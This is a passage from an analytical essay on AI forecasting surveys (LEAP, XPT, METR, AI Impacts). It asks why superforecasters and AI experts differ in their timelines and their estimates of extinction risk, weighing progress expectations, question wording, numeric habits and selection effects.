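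Asking people to assume something isn't quite the same as changing what they believe. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses an election to illustrate the difference. If voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, a forecast of the economy given a Democratic win will be pessimistic, even if the Democrats do no harm. Similarly, someone told to assume very rapid AI progress may infer that governments didn't try to slow it, and raise their risk estimate for that reason.

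### The panel

Most of the evidence since 2023 comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. The institute surveys more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public in roughly monthly rounds called waves. The experts are computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. They are a much broader group than the XPT's AI experts, who had volunteered for a tournament about existential risk.

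Panelists give probabilities, or a range of dates or amounts, and explain their reasoning. Their median forecasts don't show how widely the forecasts vary. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' early forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

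LEAP's superforecasters are also a different group from the XPT's 89, though some people may belong to both. A difference between a 2022 median and a 2026 median could therefore come from who answered. Comparing the same LEAP panelists at two dates avoids this problem.

### Superforecasters caught up with the experts

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their importance. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. These are the average expected levels in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), with a forecast about software tasks from the same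 wave:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| AI's impact by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year when AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact about twice as much as experts did, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The public's forecasts barely changed, so answering the same question twice doesn't seem to raise people's expectations by itself. About three-quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

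The scale measures impact rather than ability, so a panelist who had come to fear a disaster would also have raised their answer. But the groups' expectations about ability had converged too. The institute asked about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical work better than a 90th-percentile professional, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts expect it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047.

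In the XPT, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI had been 2060 and the experts' 2046. LEAP defines the milestone differently, and its dates are earlier because they assume that AGI will arrive. If someone gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving, their overall probability reaches 50% only when their probability assuming arrival reaches 62.5%. The median expert's probability assuming arrival reached 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it would reach 62.5% in about 2057. The thirteen-year difference between the superforecasters' XPT and LEAP dates therefore doesn't show that they brought their forecast forward by that much. We can be more confident that by 2026 they no longer expected AGI later than experts did.

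In August and September 2025, superforecasters were already more optimistic than experts on one question. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), they expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. That answer would be surprising from forecasters with a strong normalcy prior, since drug approval is slow and no such drug was yet close to the market.

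If expectations of slower progress caused most of the 2022 gap in risk estimates, most of that gap should now be gone. Asking the XPT's superforecasters about extinction again would test this, but the institute has apparently not published any new extinction estimate from them.

### Forecasts made since 2025 were still too low

The superforecasters caught up with the experts, but both groups were still underestimating AI progress. AI has since exceeded several of LEAP's early forecasts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems. The time horizon in the table is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that AI completes successfully 80% of the time.

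| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves nearly all of FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 23% of experts expected this | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | Median expert: 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | Median expert: 10% | OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |
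| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming result is imprecise because, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so each one is worth nearly seven percentage points. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved five, a score of 33%, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030.

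In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts by different groups with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters also did worse than experts on AI in the XPT. Todd's comparison is less systematic than the XPT's, since he chose the questions himself and many of them concern mathematics and coding, where AI has advanced fastest.

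Some forecasts were accurate. In a separate survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Forecasters were also nearly right on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Expecting slow change has therefore been much more accurate for the economy than for what AI can do.

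#### Why people who expected rapid progress also made the mistake

Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. His forecasts were still too low. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027.

He gives two reasons. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal steps, when low scores tend to grow by equal ratios. If scores grow by equal ratios, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and a forecaster who adds two points each time will soon be far too low. Neither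 reason involves doubting extreme outcomes.

If someone as optimistic about AI's abilities as Todd made these errors, a forecaster's low predictions of benchmark scores are poor evidence of a disposition that also lowers risk estimates. Another reason for doubt is Alexander's report that AI systems built for forecasting have also underestimated AI progress, though they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The shared error could come from human attitudes in the AI forecasters' training data, but it could equally come from forecasting methods that work badly when a trend accelerates.

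The reasons that panelists gave for their Millennium Prize forecasts show how several causes can lead to the same low number. Some of LEAP's low forecasters were scaling sceptics, who thought that language models only match patterns and that solving such problems needs new architectures. Others took an outside view. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be

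1 − e^(−t/25)

after t years, which comes to about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert gave AI 10%, 20% and 60%. The match for the first two dates may be a coincidence, but it means that the experts' short-run forecasts were no higher than a simple count of past solutions would have produced.

Many low forecasters cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. They thought the question could hardly resolve by 2027 even if AI solved a problem. Others read "substantially assist" strictly. Some of these panelists may have given a low probability even though they expected fast progress.

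### Risk estimates under slow and rapid progress

LEAP asked about the dangers of AI in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers two kinds of harm. A major harm event is one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A catastrophe is defined nearly as in the XPT: within five years, AI directly kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. The wave included no questions about extinction.

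Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about the smaller harm. They gave a 70% chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters and experts both expected errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks to be the most common sources. So superforecasters aren't generally reluctant to predict that AI will do harm, and whatever kept their extinction estimates low must apply mainly to much larger disasters.

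The LEAP superforecasters also don't seem to expect a stronger government response than the experts do. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In the 2023 collaboration, some sceptics argued that people would respond to the danger in time. If the LEAP superforecasters share that belief, they disagree with the experts about how well such measures would work rather than whether governments will act.

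For catastrophes, the institute asked panelists to assume slow or rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

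The experts' risk estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress, so b in the equation is clearly above zero for them. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that risk rises because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

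Assuming rapid rather than slow progress seems to have raised the experts' estimates of catastrophic risk from AI but not from other causes. In the rapid scenario, they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. In the slow scenario, they put the risk from AI at 2%, and the typical expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. That implies a total of nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5% for other causes. These calculations are approximate because medians don't add or divide exactly.

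#### How much of the 2022 gap this could explain

The experts' 2% and 10% are close to the XPT medians for a similar outcome, where superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI experts 12%. Different expectations of AI progress can't fully explain the gap between the two XPT groups. For that, the superforecasters would have had to be almost sure of the slow scenario and the AI experts almost sure of the rapid one, but in 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030 and the AI experts gave only 9%.

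If we use these probabilities as rough stand-ins for the chance of rapid progress, and ignore everything between the two scenarios, a person who gives rapid progress a probability p should estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at

2% + 8% × p.

That gives 2.1% for the superforecasters and 2.7% for the AI experts. Different expectations of progress by 2030 would therefore produce a ratio of about 1.3, but the actual ratio was 5.6. Expectations about later decades could raise that ratio of 1.3, but the calculation suggests that most of the gap had another cause.

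It also shows that someone who raises their estimate of the chance of rapid progress by 2030 from 10% to 50% should raise their risk estimate from 2.8% to 6%, slightly more than double. The 2023 sceptics, whose estimates of existential catastrophe were still only 0.12% after eight weeks of debate, would have had to multiply theirs by about 167 to reach the concerned group's 20%.

The institute's summary of the wave gives these conditional medians only for experts. It therefore shows that expected progress affects risk estimates, but not whether superforecasters' and experts' estimates get closer when both groups assume the same progress.

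### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The scenarios have been controversial since LEAP's first wave. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would then say each one best matched what had happened. The average expert said 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The institute at first reported these figures as the chances of slow and rapid progress.

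Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" and nearly everyone else "moderate" would answer 23%, while thinking that "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote. The predicted share equals the probability of "rapid" winning only if the panel would be unanimous. If the probability that everyone chooses "rapid" is P, and otherwise no one does, the expected share is P × 100% + (1 − P) × 0% = P. The institute accepted the point and revised its report in late 2025 to describe the figures as predicted shares of the panel.

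The critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. No scenario described AI stalling, which some panelists expected. One of the report's writers replied that because panelists were asked for the "best matching" scenario, the slow one also covered any slower progress, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached it.

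The voting problem doesn't affect the risk estimates from the ninth wave, because panelists took each scenario as given and did not predict how the panel would vote. The question about AGI relies on a future vote, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so its 80% is a probability.

If the ninth wave kept the slow scenario's original description, the experts' 2% estimate is for a world with useful AI agents and simple household robots. They would presumably give a lower estimate for a world where AI stalled, so the fivefold difference may understate how much their risk estimates depend on progress.

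### Whether superforecasters also discount good outcomes

A normalcy prior should lower expectations of benefit from AI as well as of harm. LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, asked about benefits under the same kinds of scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters also expected fewer deaths under rapid progress, but the difference between their two forecasts was smaller.

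This is consistent with superforecasters being disposed to caution about large changes of any kind. But the public's forecasts also differed less between the scenarios, and many panelists explained their forecasts by saying that poverty and weak health systems, rather than a lack of treatments, were keeping deaths high. A superforecaster who knew more about public health than the typical AI expert might give the same answer without any normalcy prior.

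Even the experts expected fairly ordinary economic growth if AI progressed rapidly by 2030. Their median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 5%, and they gave only a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Many people evidently accept that AI could surpass the best humans within a few years but don't expect it to transform the economy in the twenty years after that. Low estimates of extreme consequences are therefore not limited to superforecasters or to people who doubt what AI will be able to do.

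### The METR pilot

A small study from August 2025 comes closest to testing whether risk estimates change when people come to expect faster AI progress. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI would speed up AI research, and what would happen to the world if it did. The experts had experience in either technical AI research or forecasting AI progress.

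The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines gains from larger computers and better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much computing power to reach the same performance, its effective compute is four times as high. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR calls this a threefold acceleration.

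The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The ratio of the experts' odds to the superforecasters' fell from about 2.9 to 1.2. The superforecasters expected much faster progress once they assumed this evidence, which counts against the idea that they hold a fixed belief that nothing ever speeds up.

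The superforecasters still disagreed with the experts about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving in a single year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the median superforecaster gave a probability below 0.5% and the median expert gave one above 18%, so the experts' odds were more than 40 times as high.

Both groups gave much higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained. METR reports that the relative changes were similar. In a hypothetical case where every estimate tripled, a superforecaster's would rise from 0.3% to 0.9% and an expert's from 20% to 60%. In the equation, the two groups seem to have about the same b but very different values of a. Expecting slow progress lowered the superforecasters' estimates, but another factor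 lowered them far more.

In the pilot, experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split. A scaling sceptic can accept that effective compute will grow much faster and still doubt that it will produce AGI, so the two groups may have been assuming different futures. LEAP's rapid scenario avoids this problem because it describes what AI can do. Comparing the two groups' catastrophe estimates under that scenario would be a fairer test than the pilot.

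The sample was also tiny, and some participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two different people could have changed a median considerably. METR warns that its experts were not representative of AI researchers and calls the results only suggestive. The gap on extreme events is so large that it would probably exist with other participants too, but the claim that both groups responded in the same proportion is much less certain.

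The superforecasters attributed their low estimates to technical and physical barriers and to the likelihood that people would intervene. These reasons resemble the 2023 sceptics' arguments about robots, slow adoption and human resistance. The superforecasters also gave less than a 0.5% chance to a doubling of energy consumption, which need not harm anyone. Neither a belief that humanity is hard to kill nor confidence that AI will be safe can explain that estimate. Either a normalcy prior or knowledge of how long power stations take to build can explain it.

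## Evidence from surveys of AI researchers and from changes in question wording

If one disposition lowers both expectations of AI progress and estimates of extinction risk, the two should also be correlated among people who have never entered a forecasting tournament. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

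In the summer of 2022, as the XPT was starting, 738 AI researchers answered a survey. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. The XPT superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was also 2060. But the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the superforecasters' estimate was low mainly because they expected slow progress, researchers who expected about the same progress should have given a low estimate too.

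The comparison is rough, because AI Impacts counted disempowerment as well as extinction and set no time limit. The time limit probably matters little, since a version restricted to the next 100 years also had a median of 5% when AI Impacts added it in 2023. Including disempowerment could matter more, because many XPT participants based their low estimates on the difficulty of killing everyone. "Every task" is also a demanding standard, so the researchers may have expected the XPT's version of advanced AI somewhat before 2060.

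### Earlier dates without higher risk estimates

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and 2,778 researchers replied. These are the results that Grace and colleagues give for the three surveys:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
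| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, median | – | 5% | 5% |

The forecast date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. The median risk estimates did not change, but the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%.

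The dates are not simple medians. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to them, showing that person's probability of human-level AI by year t. It then averaged the curves of all n researchers,

F(t) = (1/n) × ΣFᵢ(t),

and reported the year in which F(t) reached 50%. Both steps involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out. However, AI Impacts used the same method in both years, and the change was also statistically significant when it tested the answers of researchers who had named years directly. AI Impacts had invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two held similar views to the rest.

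A median can also stay the same when opinions change, because many people answer with round numbers like 5% and 10%. A general rise in concern would raise the mean, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, report that the mean for extinction or disempowerment only went from 15.7% to 16.2%. With only 149 answers to that question in 2022, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −3 to +4 percentage points, so a small rise is possible but a large one is unlikely.

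Researchers' expected date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047, but their risk estimates did not rise with it. This is evidence against the idea that a normalcy prior, a general expectation that the world won't change quickly, links the two judgments. If ChatGPT had weakened that prior, researchers should have raised their risk estimates as well as bringing their dates forward. The finding is much weaker evidence against a direct path from slow progress to low risk. The question about extremely bad outcomes told researchers to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, and AI Impacts' extinction questions had no deadline in either year. A researcher who was already sure that AI would arrive eventually had no reason to change either answer when the expected date moved.

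Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' median probability of an extremely good outcome fell by half, while the date by which they expected human-level AI hardly changed. At least in the field as a whole, opinions about the speed of AI progress can change separately from opinions about its consequences.

Differences between regions fit a normalcy prior better. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others did. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% among those educated in North America or Europe, and they gave a higher probability to extremely good outcomes. A weaker normalcy prior should produce all three differences. But the regional medians were all 5% on the question about extremely bad outcomes, and researchers from different regions differ in many other ways.

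Comparing individual researchers would be more informative, and anyone could do it, because AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, LessWrong). Nobody seems to have published a correlation between the researchers' forecast dates and their risk estimates. AI Impacts also ran the survey in 2024. In October 2025 it said in its *FAQ* that the results would come out soon, but apparently they have not.

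### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

People who don't follow AI research may not know how fast AI systems are improving, and may never have heard the reasons for thinking them dangerous. Ignorance could lead them to give both low forecasts of progress and low estimates of extinction risk, without a general outlook causing either.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined part of this idea by asking AI experts what they knew about AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. Of the 111 who replied, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated their familiarity with several technical ideas and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

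The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

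The experts with the "tool" view also knew less about AI safety. Of all the experts, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the idea better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Of those who knew about scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

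A correlation of −0.23 is small, since it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Most of it could come from the few safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms because of their jobs. On whether people overstate the risks, they were about 1.5 standard deviations below everyone else. Suppose they were also 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else in familiarity. Pooling them with the others would then produce a correlation of about

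−0.09 × 0.91 × 1.5 × 1.5 = −0.18,

even if familiarity made no difference to anyone's views within either group. Concern may also come first, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety.

Field's results don't show whether less concerned experts expected slower progress, because the timing question was about when they wanted AGI, not when they expected it. Experts with the "tool" view generally wanted it sooner. The statement that most closely measured scaling scepticism was that existing methods can produce AGI. Safety researchers agreed with it more than academics did, averaging 3.6 on a five-point scale compared with 2.4, but it was not among the statements most strongly correlated with the others. These experts' level of concern was more closely related to whether they thought AI would have its own goals than to whether they thought current methods would succeed.

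Field also gave each person one of four short readings: three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed after any of them. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and five minutes of reading is unlikely to change opinions much anyway.

The 2023 sceptics, whose estimates hardly changed after a median of 80 hours on the project, are a better test of whether ignorance keeps risk estimates low. This evidence isn't decisive either, because they had already heard the arguments in the XPT and not been persuaded. Superforecasters who had given the arguments less attention might have been easier to persuade.

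Ignorance alone doesn't seem to produce estimates as low as the superforecasters'. AI Impacts found that researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Researchers who had thought about it a lot gave 9%, according to Grace and colleagues. Even if thinking about the subject caused the whole difference, it would raise estimates less than twofold, while the XPT's AI experts gave estimates eight times as high as its superforecasters did.

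### Who joins the worried groups

The XPT's experts were more likely than its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42% versus 9%) and to have spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk (44% versus 11%). The experts may have given higher estimates because the tournament attracted people who were already worried.

We can work out how large an effect community membership would need to have. Suppose that people who attend these meetups give estimates m times as high as similar people who don't, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. To produce an eightfold gap in their average estimates on a logarithmic scale, m must satisfy

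(0.42 − 0.09) × log m = log 8,

which makes m about 550. That is hard to believe. But 42% is the figure for all the experts, and attendance may have been higher among those who specialised in AI. If it was 80%, m would only need to be about 19.

Grace and colleagues report that the tournament's nuclear and biological experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, not far below the AI experts' 3%. So the experts' higher estimates don't depend on knowing a lot about AI or working in the field. They could come from whatever leads people to study catastrophes, or to spend months in a tournament about them. The AI experts' median is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49% to 10%, which slightly overlaps the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%.

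AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting worried people to its survey of AI researchers. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The survey's median estimate of extinction risk was still 5%, so people don't need to belong to a worried community to give an estimate of several percent.

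Selection can raise estimates much further, though. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend a discussion at Harvard, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts one. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the tenfold difference between the two surveys probably came from who chose to attend.

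#### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

People surveyed at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did and gave higher estimates of extinction risk. The organisers invited leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, and 59 of them agreed to have their February 2026 answers published. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Junior AI professionals, who made up much of the sample in a survey of forecasts about 2025, held similar views. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and that three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

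Some people would both expect AGI soon and think it dangerous even if the two judgments were unrelated. Suppose that 20% of people expect AGI by 2035, 20% put the risk of extinction from AI above 10%, and the two beliefs are independent. Then 4% of people hold both. They have the most reason to work on AI safety, so a meeting of AI safety leaders will include many of them. People who expect AGI soon but think it safe may work for AI companies instead, and those who think it dangerous but distant may work on something else.

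A shared disposition could also explain why people in the AI safety community both expect rapid progress and worry about extinction. People who take theoretical arguments seriously might come to hold both views and join the community because of them. Controlling for community membership would then remove part of the effect that researchers were trying to measure. To separate the effect of disposition from that of membership, they would need to measure people's dispositions before they joined, or survey a population not selected for its views on AI.

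The one correlation reported across individuals in the group is −0.25, meaning that respondents who expected AGI later tended to give lower risk estimates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the link may be due to chance. If it is real, it is about as strong as a moderate shared disposition would produce. But expecting AGI sooner could also directly raise risk estimates, or the most involved members of the community could absorb both opinions from one another.

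Selection could also make the correlation too weak. If people join the field either because they expect AGI soon or because they think it's very dangerous, members who expect it late will mostly be those who think it's very dangerous. This would partly cancel any tendency for people who expect AGI later to see less risk. So we can't use −0.25 as an estimate of the correlation among people in general.

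### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of extinction risk from AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of unlikely events with their odds, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

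The institute changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which had more effect. Percentages might lead people to choose a number from 1 to 99, while examples of very rare events might make a very small probability seem more respectable. Most respondents probably had no definite probability in mind and made one up using whatever the question supplied, so neither version shows what they actually believed.

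This also casts doubt on the AI researchers' steady median of 5%. AI Impacts considers the possibility that researchers say 5% when they mean something much smaller. If people write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", that would explain why the median was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and why researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave it too. Grace and colleagues doubt that examples would change the researchers' answers as radically, because researchers have more quantitative training and because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. The first reason is reasonable, but the second is weaker, since worried people think more about the risk and someone with a strong opinion may still not have a stable number for it.

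#### Whether superforecasters are affected

Nobody has published the same experiment with superforecasters. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, giving a personal view, expected tournament participants to be less affected than the public because most of the experts already had opinions about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. One reader replied that the effect could still be large, since an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would be a factor of 750.

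Superforecasters and experts answered the same questions, so wording could explain the difference between them only if it affected one group more than the other. The difference in effect wouldn't need to be large, because on a logarithmic scale the eightfold gap in the XPT is only about 15% of the change that the institute produced in the public's answers by changing the wording.

The XPT's background material may have influenced the AI experts more than the superforecasters. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' first median was 6%, so the list may have influenced them. The superforecasters had the same list but began at 0.5%, so they either resisted its influence or had strong reasons of their own for going lower.

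#### How a habit could look like a worldview

Suppose that each person's answer to a question about an unfamiliar danger, measured in log odds, is

answer = belief + habit,

where the belief differs from one danger to the next but the habit is the same for all of them. One person's habit might be to round up to 1% or 5%, and another's to add zeroes. Even if people's beliefs about different dangers were completely unrelated, the correlation between their answers on any two dangers would be

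Var(habit) / [Var(habit) + Var(belief)].

If people's habits in writing small numbers varied as much as their beliefs, those habits alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. The high correlation between estimates of AI, biological and nuclear risks in the XPT could therefore come partly from these habits rather than from a shared view of how fragile the world is.

People who are reluctant to give high probabilities to unfamiliar events may give low estimates of extinction risk and also seem to expect slow AI progress when a question asks for a probability. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the probability of human-level AI within fixed periods, and the other half for the number of years until the probability reached fixed levels. In 2023, the researchers who gave probabilities implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while those who gave years implied a 50% chance within 17.

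AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so its released data could show how much this matters. If the habit links late dates to low risk, the correlation should be clearly stronger among researchers who gave probabilities than among those who gave years. An equally strong correlation in both groups would mean that the link comes from something else.

Such a habit can't explain why the superforecasters predicted the Olympiad gold too late, but it could still have lowered their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk. To find out, the institute would need to repeat its experiment with superforecasters, varying the format and the examples separately. It should also ask about strange but welcome events, to separate the habit from a belief that humanity is hard to kill.
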